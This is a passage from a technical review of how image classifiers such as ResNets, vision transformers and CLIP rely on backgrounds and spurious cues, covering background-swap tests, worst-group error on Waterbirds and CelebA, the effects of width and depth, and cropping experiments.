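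The four categories that gained most from the scene were forks, spoons, computer mice and rackets. People hold all of these, so hands may have been useful context. But the second network also received the table and everything else outside the box, and the experiment didn't test hands separately.

### Background tests from 2024 to 2026

Background tests now cover many more kinds of models. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) applied variants of ImageNet-9 to 72 classifiers. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (Li, 2026) built a new test for 40 ImageNet classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers.

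Li pasted eight kinds of animal and vehicle onto eight kinds of background, such as grass, snow and sea. Li used half of the classifiers to find the pairing that lowered accuracy the most, with a different background for each kind of object. This pairing put aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. Li then tested the other half of the classifiers on new photographs.

Pasting alone can change a classifier's answers, so Li also pasted each object back into its own photograph. If this changed the number of correct answers by more than 8 out of 800, Li excluded the classifier. Among the 14 remaining classifiers, mean accuracy was 50.3% with random pairings and 43.7% with the hardest pairing.

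The least accurate classifiers lost the most accuracy. The rank correlation between a classifier's drop in accuracy and its ImageNet accuracy was −0.91 on the first set of photographs and −0.80 on the new set. The arithmetic of error rates is a less likely explanation here than in the ResNet study, because average accuracy was near 50% and could rise or fall by many points.

The result still doesn't isolate the effect of depth or width, because each classifier came from a different architecture family and their training data also differed. The 15 classifiers trained only on ImageNet lost 7.2 points on average, compared with 4.6 points for the five trained on additional photographs.

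A background can also be difficult without being unusual. Buildings caused the largest loss for aeroplanes, although 37% of COCO's aeroplane photographs contain a building. Buildings may confuse a classifier because they have many edges and details, or because they resemble objects with another label. Li's test therefore measures sensitivity to backgrounds in general, not only reliance on familiar context.

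### Models that learn from captions

OpenAI trained CLIP, introduced in 2021, to match pictures with their captions. CLIP can classify a photograph by comparing it with the name of each label, so it doesn't need training on ImageNet's labels. Its image encoder is usually a vision transformer.

Learning from captions didn't remove the effect of backgrounds. In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but only 70.1% on land. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) found CLIP models more robust than other ImageNet models to six of ten kinds of variation, including texture and shape, but similarly robust to variation in background.

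CounterAnimal, a test from 2024, uses real photographs of animals on common and uncommon backgrounds. According to *SwordBench* (2026), CLIP models do reasonably well on the common backgrounds and significantly worse on the uncommon ones, such as grass behind a polar bear. Real photographs avoid the artefacts of pasting, but the animals in the two groups can also differ in pose, size or visibility.

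These differences seem to matter. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) replaced the backgrounds in CounterAnimal with grey and cropped the pictures to the animal. For two large CLIP-type models, the gaps between the groups stayed at about 10% and 6%. Since the original backgrounds were gone, they can't explain the remaining gaps.

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) reached a similar conclusion with heat maps in *Concept Regions Matter*. They masked groups of similar image patches inside CLIP, measured the effect on its answer, and checked whether the most important patches lay on the object or the background. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of animals on common backgrounds and 46.6% on uncommon ones. The share the researchers attributed to the background was almost the same in both groups, at 6.2% and 7.3%. In most of the other errors, CLIP confused similar animals, such as jaguars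 and cheetahs.

The researchers then used an image-editing model to put objects from 33 ImageNet categories into 20 kinds of scene, and tested 18 CLIP-type models on the 33,000 resulting pictures. Several of the models differ in size but have the same training data. The last column below, calculated from the other two, estimates how many of the pictures each model got wrong because of the background.

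| Model | Training data | Accuracy on new backgrounds (%) | Share of errors due to background (%) | Background errors, share of all pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 52.2 | 15.6 | 7.5 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 56.5 | 17.1 | 7.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | DataComp-1B | 55.7 | 14.2 | 6.3 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 62.2 | 15.7 | 5.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 59.7 | 16.9 | 6.8 |
| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 60.2 | 16.4 | 6.5 |
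| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 61.6 | 17.8 | 6.8 |

B, L, H and bigG are increasing sizes, and the number after the slash is the width of each patch in pixels. Larger models made fewer errors overall, but they made about as many background errors as smaller models with the same training data. On this measure, size had little effect on reliance on the background. The larger models have both more layers and more channels, so the comparison can't separate the effects of depth and width. It also depends on heat maps to identify the cause of each error.

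Shrinking the object changed the background's share of errors much more than changing the model's size did. When Agarwal and colleagues made the objects smaller, that share roughly doubled in most models, rising from 17.8% to 32.7% in ViT-bigG. The effect of patch size varied with the training, although they concluded that smaller patches reduce reliance on the background. With DataComp-1B training, the background's share fell from 23.6% with 32-pixel patches to 14.2% with 16-pixel ones, but with OpenAI's training it rose slightly, from 14.0% to 15.6%.

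*From What to How* (2025) also found that larger CLIP models were consistently better at separating an object from its spurious cues. It used the same kind of score as Neuhaus and colleagues and included 50 of their cues. However, the larger models were also better at distinguishing the object from unrelated ImageNet objects, so the improvement may reflect better recognition in general rather than less reliance on context.

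The training method can affect how much a model relies on background context, even among models with similar accuracy. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) introduced a new way of learning from pictures and captions and compared it with other methods on ImageNet-9. The models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, but those trained with the new method lost the least accuracy when the background changed.

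Large multimodal models, which can answer questions about a picture, also have trouble with unusual scenes. In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) tested 18 of them on COCO photographs that contained an unexpected object or lacked an expected one. Performance fell significantly in both cases. Such models can miss an object that doesn't suit the scene, or report one that isn't there because the scene suggests it. For example, a model might overlook a harmonica on a workbench, or report one in the hands of a person eating corn.

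## Training experiments that vary width when context misleads

Background tests on already trained ImageNet networks gave mixed results on the effect of width, partly because they compared only one or two wide networks with ordinary ones. Researchers can test width more directly by training the same design at many widths on photographs with a known spurious cue, and then measuring how often each version fails when the cue points to the wrong label.

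In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) varied the width of models trained on two collections of photographs in which a cue was sometimes misleading. Larger models made fewer errors on average but more errors where the cue was misleading. Later experiments with other training methods mostly found no such harm, and in some of them larger models did better.

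### Groups, worst-group error and reweighting

The Waterbirds dataset consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. A classifier must label each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training set, most waterbirds appear against an ocean or lake and most landbirds against a forest. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land.

CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs. Here the label is whether the person has blond hair, and the spurious cue is gender. The 162,770 training photographs include about 22,900 of blond women but only 1,387 of blond men. For other hair colours, the numbers of women and men are similar.

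Each combination of label and cue is a group, so both collections have four groups. The worst-group error is the error rate on whichever group g the model handles worst:

worst-group error = max over g of (misclassified photographs in g / photographs in g)

Worst-group error can be much higher than average error. Suppose a classifier calls every blond man dark-haired and makes no other mistakes. On photographs with the same mix of people as the training set, its average error would be 0.9%, but its worst-group error would be 100%.

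Ordinary training minimises the average loss, where the loss ℓ_i is a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label of photograph i:

L = (1/n) × Σ_i ℓ_i

Blond men have little effect on this average because there are so few of them. Reweighting divides each photograph's loss by p_g, its group's share of the training set:

L_reweighted = (1/n) × Σ_i ℓ_i / p_g(i)

All four groups then have the same total weight. In CelebA, the loss for a photograph of a blond man is multiplied by about 117, more than 16 times the weight for a photograph of a blond woman. This method requires someone to record the group of every training photograph.

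### Larger models trained with reweighting

Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-10 networks on CelebA with reweighting, varying the starting width from 1 to 96 channels. An ordinary ResNet starts with 64. As width increased, average error fell, but worst-group error rose from 25.6% to over 60%. The narrowest network misclassified 12.4% of its worst training group, while the widest networks fitted all their training photographs.

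The Waterbirds experiment increased the size of the model in a different way. The researchers passed each picture through a ResNet-18 that had already been through training on ImageNet, and kept its weights fixed. They multiplied its final features, x, by a matrix of random weights, W, and set negative results to zero:

new features = max(0, Wx)

A linear classifier then chose the label from these new features. The researchers increased the number of features from 1 to 10,000. The lowest worst-group error, 26.6%, came from a model with 90 features, which misclassified 17.7% of its worst training group. Models that fitted every training picture had worst-group errors of at least 42.4%, although their average error was lower.

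In both collections, the large models did worst on the smallest groups, which were blond men in CelebA and waterbirds on land in Waterbirds. The models had classified every training example from these groups correctly, but they did so by what Sagawa and colleagues call memorising, which didn't help them classify new examples.

### Why a large model might keep the spurious cue

The groups in real photographs can differ in many ways besides the cue, so Sagawa and colleagues also simulated the problem. They generated 3,000 training points, each with a label y and a spurious attribute a, each either +1 or −1. The label and attribute matched in 90% of the points and differed in the other 300. Each point had 100 core features, drawn at random with mean y and variance 100, and 100 spurious features, drawn with mean a and variance 1.

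The average of the core features has a standard deviation of √(100/100) = 1, so it has the wrong sign for about 16% of points. The average of the spurious features has a standard deviation of √(1/100) = 0.1, so it gives the right value of a almost every time.

A model large enough to fit all 3,000 points can either use only the core features and memorise the roughly 480 points where they are misleading, or use only the spurious features and memorise the 300 exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues proposed that training favours the solution that requires less memorising, which here is the spurious one. A small model can't memorise the exceptions, and reweighting makes errors on them count more, so it does better with the core features.

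The simulation produced the same pattern as the photographs. The lowest worst-group error was 28.5%, from a small model, while that of very large models levelled off at about 55%. These large models did very well on the points where a matched y. When the researchers replaced the spurious features with uninformative noise, extra size no longer hurt, and a large model had the lowest worst-group error.

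In the simulation, extra size increased worst-group error only under two conditions:

- The exceptions had to be rare. When a matched y for only half of the points, relying on the spurious features would have meant memorising 1,500 exceptions, and large models had lower worst-group error than all the small ones.
- The spurious features had to be informative enough compared with the core features. Small models outperformed large ones only when the variance of the core features was at least as high as that of the spurious features.

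Sagawa and colleagues also proved that the effect can occur in a simpler linear model. Each example has one core feature, one spurious feature and many noise features. Because the noise is different for every example, the model can memorise an example by adding weights that match its noise, with almost no effect on its other answers. Each memorised example makes the weights larger. Among all the solutions that fit the training set, training picks the one with the smallest total squared weight, ‖w‖², for which the paper derives these limits:

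using the spurious feature: ‖w‖² ≤ c₁ + c₂ × (number of exceptions)

using only the core feature: ‖w‖² ≥ c₃ × (number of training examples)

Here c₁, c₂ and c₃ don't depend on either number. If exceptions are rare enough, the spurious solution has smaller weights, so the model learns it. With at most one exception in 2,001 examples and suitable noise levels, the worst-group error of a sufficiently large model is at least two-thirds. Without the noise features, this error can be below a quarter. The proof requires exceptions to be far rarer than in the simulation, where they made up a tenth of the points.

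Memorising exceptions can also keep a model reliant on a spurious cue in ordinary training. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, trained models on a toy problem in which a strong cue matched the label 90% of the time. The models learned the cue first. They then learned the core feature to correct their remaining errors, unless each example had its own noise, in which case they memorised the exceptions and kept relying on the cue. This supports the memorisation argument, but the experiment varied the data and kept model size fixed.

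By the same logic, an over-parameterised network could use a face and hands to recognise most harmonicas and memorise the few training photographs of harmonicas in shop windows. It would make no training errors but would fail to recognise a harmonica in a new photograph of a shop window.

A network can rely more on a cue than on the object even when the cue is no more reliable. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, trained a ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both helped predict the label. The network relied more on the larger shape's colour, even when that colour was less reliable. In the Waterbirds dataset, enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or removing the background's colour each improved accuracy on birds with misleading backgrounds. A network could likewise rely more on a face than on a harmonica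 if the face fills much more of the photograph.

### Limits of the width result

Sagawa and colleagues found that extra width did harm under reweighting, where it removed most of the benefit that reweighting gave to small networks. With ordinary training, worst-group error was above 50% on CelebA at every width and about 44% on Waterbirds, so greater width didn't make CelebA networks fail more.

This may be because, as in the linear model, reweighted and ordinary training lead to the same classifier once a model can fit every training example. Some forms of weighting still have an effect, though. *Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error for "importance-weighted" estimators in the overparameterized regime* (2024) found that a larger weight on minority examples can improve robustness even in over-parameterised linear models, though it lowers average accuracy.

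This limits what we can conclude from the experiment about VGG, ResNet and Inception. Their designers didn't reweight ImageNet photographs by whether a harmonica appeared with a player, and the standard labels don't record this. Models trained in the ordinary way can still come to rely on spurious cues, particularly simple ones. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), models relied almost exclusively on cues such as the opacity of a watermark, and their accuracy on minority groups dropped steeply.

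Width also matters less if a wide network can't fit every training example. Sagawa and colleagues prevented large networks from doing so with a much stronger penalty on large weights, which greatly reduced the worst-group error of large reweighted models. A small network was still best on CelebA, but extra size now seemed to help on Waterbirds.

Neither collection tests whether a wider network relies more on backgrounds. The Waterbirds models had a background cue, but they differed only in the number of random features added to the same ResNet-18. The CelebA networks did differ in width, but their cue was gender. The face counts as context because it is outside the hair, so CelebA is somewhat similar to the harmonica problem. However, gender can also affect the length and style of the hair, so a network could use the cue without looking at the face.

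### Removing examples instead of reweighting them

If the memorisation argument is right, large models should stop relying on the cue once the exceptions are no longer rare. Sagawa and colleagues tested this by subsampling, or randomly discarding photographs until every group was as small as the smallest one. This left 3.4% of the training photographs in CelebA and 4.6% in Waterbirds.

With subsampling, larger models had lower average and worst-group error. On CelebA, a large network had an average error of 11.1% and a worst-group error of 15.1%. The best small network trained with reweighting on all the photographs had almost the same average error, 11.3%, but a worst-group error of 25.6%. Increasing width can therefore raise or lower worst-group error, depending on how training handles the rare groups.

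Subsampling also requires group labels, but Bayat and colleagues developed a method that doesn't. It uses a model's predictions on held-out examples to find the ones the model would probably get wrong, then focuses the final model's training on them. Without any group labels, this raised accuracy on the worst group from 66.4% to 88.1% on Waterbirds and from 54.3% to 89.9% on CelebA.

### Larger pretrained networks

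Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, studied ordinary training because people often don't know the groups in their data. They varied depth and width separately, comparing members of the ResNet and VGG families for depth, and ResNet-18s with a quarter, half, three-quarters and all of the usual channels for width. Some networks started from weights learned on ImageNet and others from random weights.

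In pretrained networks, greater depth and greater width both lowered worst-group error on Waterbirds. Going from ResNet-18 to ResNet-152 reduced it by about 18%. On CelebA, neither depth nor width made much difference. For ResNets trained from random weights, size made little difference on either dataset.

The improvement on Waterbirds doesn't prove that larger networks relied less on the background. They had also learned better features from ImageNet, which includes many birds, and a network that recognises birds better will make fewer errors in every group. Ordinary training still performed poorly on the worst Waterbirds group, for which the paper lists an accuracy of 39.5%, compared with 84.6% for group DRO, a method that uses group labels to minimise the loss of the worst group.

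LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found that the effect of size also depends on how researchers balance the labels. The Waterbirds dataset has 3.3 times as many landbirds as waterbirds, and CelebA has 5.7 times as many non-blond people as blond people. Balancing labels is easier than balancing groups because researchers don't have to record the background or the person's gender.

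The researchers fine-tuned six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2, a recent convolutional network, from its ImageNet weights. With a suitable balancing method, larger versions had lower worst-group error on both datasets, even among versions that fitted every training example. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, larger versions had the same or higher worst-group error.

The best method depended on which groups were rare. Discarding photographs of people with other hair colours worked well on CelebA because it kept all the blond men. On Waterbirds, discarding landbirds made results worse because it removed some of the few landbirds on water. Repeating or upweighting photographs of blond people worked on CelebA at first, but the benefit disappeared during long training. LaBonte and colleagues think the models overfitted the blond men, which would fit the memorisation argument.

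The table compares the experiments on the two collections.

| Study and collection | What increased | Starting weights | Correction for rare groups or labels | Worst-group error as size increased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues, CelebA | Width of ResNet-10 | Random | Groups reweighted | Rose |
| Sagawa and colleagues, Waterbirds | Random features | Fixed ImageNet features | Groups reweighted | Rose |
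| Sagawa and colleagues, both | As above | As above | None | Stayed high |
| Sagawa and colleagues, both | As above | As above | Groups subsampled | Fell |
| Pham and colleagues, Waterbirds | Depth or width | ImageNet | None | Fell |
| Pham and colleagues, CelebA | Depth or width | ImageNet | None | Changed little |
| Pham and colleagues, both | Depth or width | Random | None | Changed little |
| LaBonte and colleagues, both | Size of ConvNeXt-V2 | ImageNet | Labels balanced by a suitable method | Fell |

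Pham and colleagues' results contradict those of Sagawa and colleagues less than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Neither team found that larger networks had higher worst-group error in ordinary training. They do differ on Waterbirds, where larger networks improved in one study but not in the other. Pham and colleagues used a different pretrained network at each size and fine-tuned all of its layers, whereas Sagawa and colleagues used the same fixed ResNet-18 features at every size.

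The results of LaBonte and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the reweighting experiments, because their models kept improving after they could fit every training example. Pretraining could explain this, since it gives a model useful core features before it is trained on data with the spurious cue. LaBonte and colleagues also balanced labels instead of groups and used a newer architecture. When they added label balancing to the ResNet experiments of Pham and colleagues, it strengthened the benefit of size on Waterbirds. On CelebA, it lowered worst-group error but didn't change the trend with size, so architecture seems to matter too, at least for CelebA.

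### Varying depth and width separately

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, varied depth and width in separate experiments with a cue they controlled exactly. They used CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs with 100 labels, and randomly sorted the labels into a positive and a negative class. They inverted the colours of more negative photographs than positive ones, so that inverted colours became a spurious cue for the negative class.

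They measured bias amplification, which is how far a network exaggerates the link between the cue and the class. Suppose 80% of inverted photographs are negative and 80% of normal ones are positive. A network that labels 85% of the inverted photographs negative and 85% of the normal ones positive has a bias amplification of 0.05, while one that reproduces the original 80% scores zero.

The researchers started with a 110-layer ResNet with 16 channels in its first layer. They varied its depth from 8 to 110 layers in one experiment and its first-layer width from 4 to 64 channels in another. They trained 20 networks for each setting. In both experiments, bias amplification fell and then rose as the network grew, while accuracy rose throughout.

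Hall and colleagues suggest different reasons for the two ends of this curve. A very small network may have to rely on the inverted colours because they are easy to detect. A large one can detect both the object and the cue, and may use the cue to become more confident. If real photographs produce a similar curve, a comparison of only two sizes could find that the larger network relies either more or less on context, depending on where those sizes fall on the curve. This could be one reason why comparisons of one ordinary network with one wide one disagree.

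Hermann and colleagues also varied depth and width, using small fully connected networks and simulated data. The core feature predicted the label correctly 90% of the time and the spurious feature 85% of the time, but the spurious feature was 64 times as strong in the input. The networks relied on the spurious feature more than a statistically optimal classifier would, and this excess grew with depth. The researchers drew no similar conclusion about width.

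The ResNet background tests showed the opposite trend, with the deepest networks least affected by unfamiliar scenes. The simulated networks had no convolutional layers and learned from only 3,200 examples, so their results may be weak evidence about a ResNet trained on ImageNet. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) also found that width and depth had opposite effects in over-parameterised networks, where extra width improved accuracy on new data and extra depth reduced it. It measured general accuracy without a spurious cue, so it offers only indirect evidence about context.

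### Size and spurious cues in models trained on captions

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 CLIP-type models without training them further. Besides CelebA, they used UrbanCars, whose images show a city car or a country car with two spurious cues, a background and another object. For example, a country car might appear on a city street beside a traffic light. The two car labels, two kinds of background and two kinds of object make eight groups.

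Larger models usually had higher ImageNet accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.68. The correlation between size and accuracy on the worst group was 0.48 for CelebA and 0.05 for UrbanCars. The UrbanCars correlation rose to 0.19 with different text descriptions of the labels, so it depends partly on the wording.

The models in those correlations differed in more than size, so the researchers also made 26 comparisons between models that differed only in the size of their vision transformer.

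| Test | Average change with greater size (points) | Comparisons in which accuracy rose |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | +2.63 | 25 of 26 |
| CelebA, accuracy on the worst group | −0.56 | 10 of 26 |
| UrbanCars, accuracy on the worst group | −4.22 | 12 of 26 |

The UrbanCars average combines very large changes in both directions. As size increased among four models trained on LAION-2B, accuracy on the worst group went from 72.8% to 48.8%, then to 70.0% and 78.4%. The results therefore don't establish that larger models rely more on context, though they do show that higher ImageNet accuracy doesn't guarantee better performance when the context is misleading. Depth and width also increased together in these models.

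Model size correlated more strongly with accuracy when the context was helpful. Across all the models, the correlation was 0.52 when the background and the other object both matched the car, and 0.16 when neither did. Sarridis and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models are better at using context.

The number of training pictures was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.41 with accuracy on the worst UrbanCars group. Selecting the pictures carefully also seemed to help. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered collection, averaged 78.7% on that group, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. The two sets of models also differed in design, which may explain some of the gap.

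## Errors of wide and deep networks on hard images

Two networks can have the same accuracy and still misclassify different photographs. If wide networks relied on context more than equally accurate deep ones, they should make more errors on photographs where the context is missing or misleading, such as one of a harmonica in a shop window, and fewer on others.

### Wide and deep networks with equal accuracy

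Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, compared the errors of wide and deep networks. They started with ResNet-50, whose blocks form four stages, and changed only the third stage. The deep version has 17 blocks there instead of 6, for 83 layers overall. The wide version keeps the 6 blocks but gives them 2.8 times as many channels. They trained 100 copies of each from different random weights. The deep networks averaged 78.00% top-1 accuracy and the wide ones 77.97%, so, unlike in most of the earlier comparisons, overall accuracy can't explain differences in their errors.

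The wide and deep networks differed significantly on 419 of the 1,000 labels, when chance alone would produce about 50. Three of the five labels on which the wide networks had the largest advantage were scenes: seashore, library and bookshop. On 68 labels for structures and geological formations, the wide networks scored 74.9% and the deep ones 74.6%. The deep networks scored higher on 62 labels for consumer goods, by 72.4% to 72.1%. Both scored 81.6% on dogs.

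These differences are real but tiny. ImageNet has 50 validation photographs per label, so 0.3 points is about ten of the 3,400 scene photographs and nine of the 3,100 consumer goods photographs. The researchers found the differences in half of the networks and measured them again in the other half. For consumer goods, the gap shrank from 0.41 points to 0.3, as often happens when researchers pick the largest of many differences and measure it again.

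Better scene recognition doesn't imply more use of context. The label "seashore" names the whole scene, so almost nothing in the photograph counts as context. A network with good detectors for sand and water could use them as evidence for a pelican, or it could ignore them when a pelican is present. Swapping the pelican's background would test this, but Nguyen and colleagues didn't alter any photographs. Xiao and colleagues did swap backgrounds, and they found no consistent effect of width.

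The deep networks' advantage on consumer goods is just as hard to interpret. The group includes clothing, and Yang and colleagues found faces in most clothing photographs. The deep networks could be better at recognising the clothes or at using the people wearing them as context. Harmonicas belong to another group, devices, on which the wide and deep networks both scored 72.9%.

Labels account for only 11% of the variation in how wide and deep networks differ from image to image. Nguyen and colleagues looked more closely at individual images in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs with ten labels, by comparing 62-layer ResNets with 14-layer ones of twice the width. Both kinds averaged about 94.1% accuracy, but they differed in which images they tended to get right, much more than two groups of networks with the same architecture did. Architecture therefore affects which images a network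 misclassifies, but the comparison doesn't establish whether context is the reason.

### Errors that most networks share

The differences are small partly because nearly all models get many of the same images right or wrong. Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, tested 11 very different models on ImageNet's validation photographs, including ResNet-152, a BagNet, a vision transformer and CLIP. They called an image trivial if at least 10 models got it right and impossible if at least 10 got it wrong. They found that 46.0% of the images were trivial and 11.5% were impossible. Only the remaining 42.5% were of much use for comparing the models.

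The researchers also trained variants of ResNet-18, changing things like the random starting weights, the order of the training photographs or the architecture. They measured how far each variant's errors matched those of the original with a statistic called error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two networks agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of images. κ is 0 if they agree exactly this often and 1 if they agree on every image.

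κ was about 0.7 for every variant, which for two such networks means agreement on about 87% of images. Switching from ResNet-18 to DenseNet-121, a much deeper network, changed the errors hardly more than allowing tiny random variations in the hardware's calculations. Results were similar when the researchers started from VGG-11 instead. All 13 ResNet-18 variants were right on 48.2% of the images. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been below 1%.

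Without the trivial and impossible images, κ fell sharply, in many cases to nearly zero. Part of this drop occurs because the selection removes images on which the networks agree. Meding and colleagues point out that two networks could still agree on the remaining images, and conclude that differences in design matter more than results on the whole test set suggest.

However, much of the disagreement on these middle images may be random. On average, 12.4% of a single ResNet-18's answers switched between right and wrong from one pass through the training data to the next. If one copy of VGG-19 recognises a particular harmonica and one copy of ResNet-50 doesn't, the difference may not be due to their architectures. Nguyen and colleagues averaged over many copies, which separates the effect of architecture from chance.

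Different networks also have trouble with many of the same training images. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) recorded when a network misclassified a training example it had earlier classified correctly. They found that networks forget some examples often and others never, and that this pattern carries over from one architecture to another.

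### Why an image is hard

Context can help or harm on a hard image, depending on what makes it hard.

| Source of difficulty | Example | Possible effect of context |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous label | A harmonica and a microphone, both prominent | The network may name the other object |
| Unusual pose or setting | A cow in the sea | The setting suggests a wrong label |
| Small or hidden object | A harmonica almost covered by hands | Context may supply most of the evidence |
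| Rare type | A harmonica of an unusual shape | A familiar setting may make up for the unfamiliar object |

Meding and colleagues asked eight people to rate 300 images, split equally among trivial, impossible and in-between ones. The networks' average accuracy was 64% on images with a clear main object and 37% on images without one. It was 61% when the object looked normal and 34% when its orientation, location, size or viewpoint was very odd. The raters often disagreed about oddness, and none of these factors fully explained which images were hard.

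People can still usually tell which images are hard for the networks. In another experiment, nine people saw pairs of images, one that every network classified correctly and one that every network got wrong. They picked the easier image 81% of the time.

Ambiguous labels explain only some of the errors. Near-identical labels do cause errors, and "sunglass", which ImageNet lists separately from "sunglasses", was among the ten labels on which the original ResNet-18 did worst. But human raters disagreed about the labels of about 9% of the in-between images, almost exactly the rate for the whole validation set, and most of the impossible images had no known label errors.

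A more detailed catalogue comes from Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-X*. Annotators compared each of the 50,000 validation photographs with three typical photographs of the same label and marked what was different, choosing from 16 factors such as pose, background, size and texture. The researchers then calculated an error ratio for each factor:

error ratio = (error rate on images with the factor) / (error rate on all images)

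A network's error ratio for a factor, such as a partly hidden object, is its error rate on images with that factor divided by its error rate on all images. A ratio of 2 means it makes errors twice as often on those images. A vision transformer's highest ratios, between 2.0 and 2.1, were for unusual textures, partly hidden objects and unusual subtypes, such as a minivan among cars. The pattern was similar across 2,200 models, regardless of architecture or training method, and a model's overall accuracy largely predicted its accuracy on each factor.

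This suggests that networks fail on similar kinds of images, but it doesn't rule out differences in their use of context. The paper mostly groups models by training method and gives no separate ratios for VGG, ResNet and Inception. The models also did relatively well on images marked for background, but annotators marked about 70% of all images this way. The mark only means that the background differs from those in three typical photographs, so both a harmonica player in a kitchen and a harmonica on the seabed could receive it.

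One factor covers objects partly hidden by a person, including objects in someone's hands. The best models were almost as accurate on these images as on the rest, and models trained on more data did better on them than other models. These models may be better at recognising the visible part of the object, or they may be using the hands. There are only 105 such images, and Youbi Idrissi and colleagues didn't test the models with the hands removed.

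The paper tests ResNet-50s trained on random crops of different minimum sizes. Smaller crops made the networks better at handling unusual poses and partly visible objects, but worse at recognising unusual subtypes. The paper describes the effect on unusual backgrounds inconsistently, so it doesn't settle whether training on small crops reduces reliance on context.

### Cropping towards the object

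ObjectNet is a test set of household objects that people photographed at home in varied positions and from different angles. Its creators, Barbu et al. (2019), reported that leading networks were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on it than on ImageNet. Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, argued that part of this drop came from clutter. ObjectNet photographs usually show several objects, while ImageNet photographs often show a single object close up.

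Borji drew boxes around the objects in 18,574 photographs, covering the 113 categories that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. Six networks, including AlexNet, VGG-19, GoogLeNet, Inception-v3 and ResNet-152, then classified both the full photographs and the contents of the boxes. Cropping raised accuracy by roughly 20 to 30 points in all six. For bananas, it rose from 26.9% to 70.3%. Accuracy was still well below that on ImageNet.

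Cropping removes the surroundings, but it also removes competing objects and enlarges the target object, so the gain doesn't prove that context misled the networks. A banana that spans a tenth of the picture's width becomes ten times as wide after cropping. The networks might have gained almost as much if the banana had been enlarged with its original surroundings still visible.

Borji also tested whether the networks did badly on full photographs only because they hadn't been trained on clutter. Three ResNet-18s, all pretrained on ImageNet, were trained on ten COCO categories, one with full photographs, one with photographs cropped to the object's bounding box, and one with objects cut out and placed on a dark background. Each was then tested on the same kind of picture. Accuracy was 66.9% on full photographs, 78% on crops and 80.3% on cut-outs. Training on full photographs therefore didn't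 remove the advantage of cropping, although each network had only 700 training photographs. With 300 test photographs, the difference between crops and cut-outs is within sampling error.

Surroundings helped in two earlier experiments. AlexNet did worse on ImageNet photographs when Zhu and colleagues cropped them to the object, and VGG-16 did better when Wu, Wu and Kreiman gave it the rest of the scene as well. These results are compatible with Borji's, because context seems to help when including it doesn't make the object smaller. ImageNet objects are usually large already, so cropping adds little detail and removes useful context. Wu, Wu and Kreiman's network received the scene through a separate route, so the object stayed large.

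Hands appear often in ObjectNet and hide part of many objects, such as socks and shovels. But safety pins, which people often held up for the camera, were the easiest category for almost all the networks, both in images cropped to the object's box and in full photographs. Borji attributes this to the pins appearing alone and at a similar distance from the camera. The fingers could also have served as a cue, and covering them would be a simple test.

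### The best zoom and the background alone

In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) resized each photograph to 36 scales and took a crop from nine positions at each scale, for 324 versions in total. They counted a photograph as classifiable under the best zoom if a network classified at least one version correctly. They repeated part of the test with the object's bounding box masked, and again with everything outside the box masked.

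| Network | Full photograph, standard crop (%) | Full photograph, best zoom (%) | Object only, standard crop (%) | Background only, standard crop (%) | Background only, best zoom (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.2 | 90.0 | 42.4 | 3.7 | 22.0 |
| VGG-16 | 71.4 | 95.3 | 63.8 | 5.4 | 27.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.5 | 95.2 | 59.8 | 4.9 | 25.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.8 | 96.8 | 68.0 | 6.2 | 30.3 |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.8 | 97.2 | 67.5 | 9.7 | 39.7 |
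| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.0 | 96.8 | 74.5 | 9.5 | 36.9 |

The accuracy gap between AlexNet and ResNet-50 falls from 19.6 points with the standard crop to 6.7 with the best zoom. Taesiri and colleagues suggest that newer networks may owe much of their accuracy to finding the right region rather than describing it better. If so, deeper networks would be better at ignoring distracting surroundings, which would fit the background tests of Seijdel and colleagues. But allowing hundreds of attempts narrows the gap between any two networks, because both approach 100%. Choosing the best zoom also requires knowing the right answer, so the best-zoom accuracies are upper limits that a real system could not reach.

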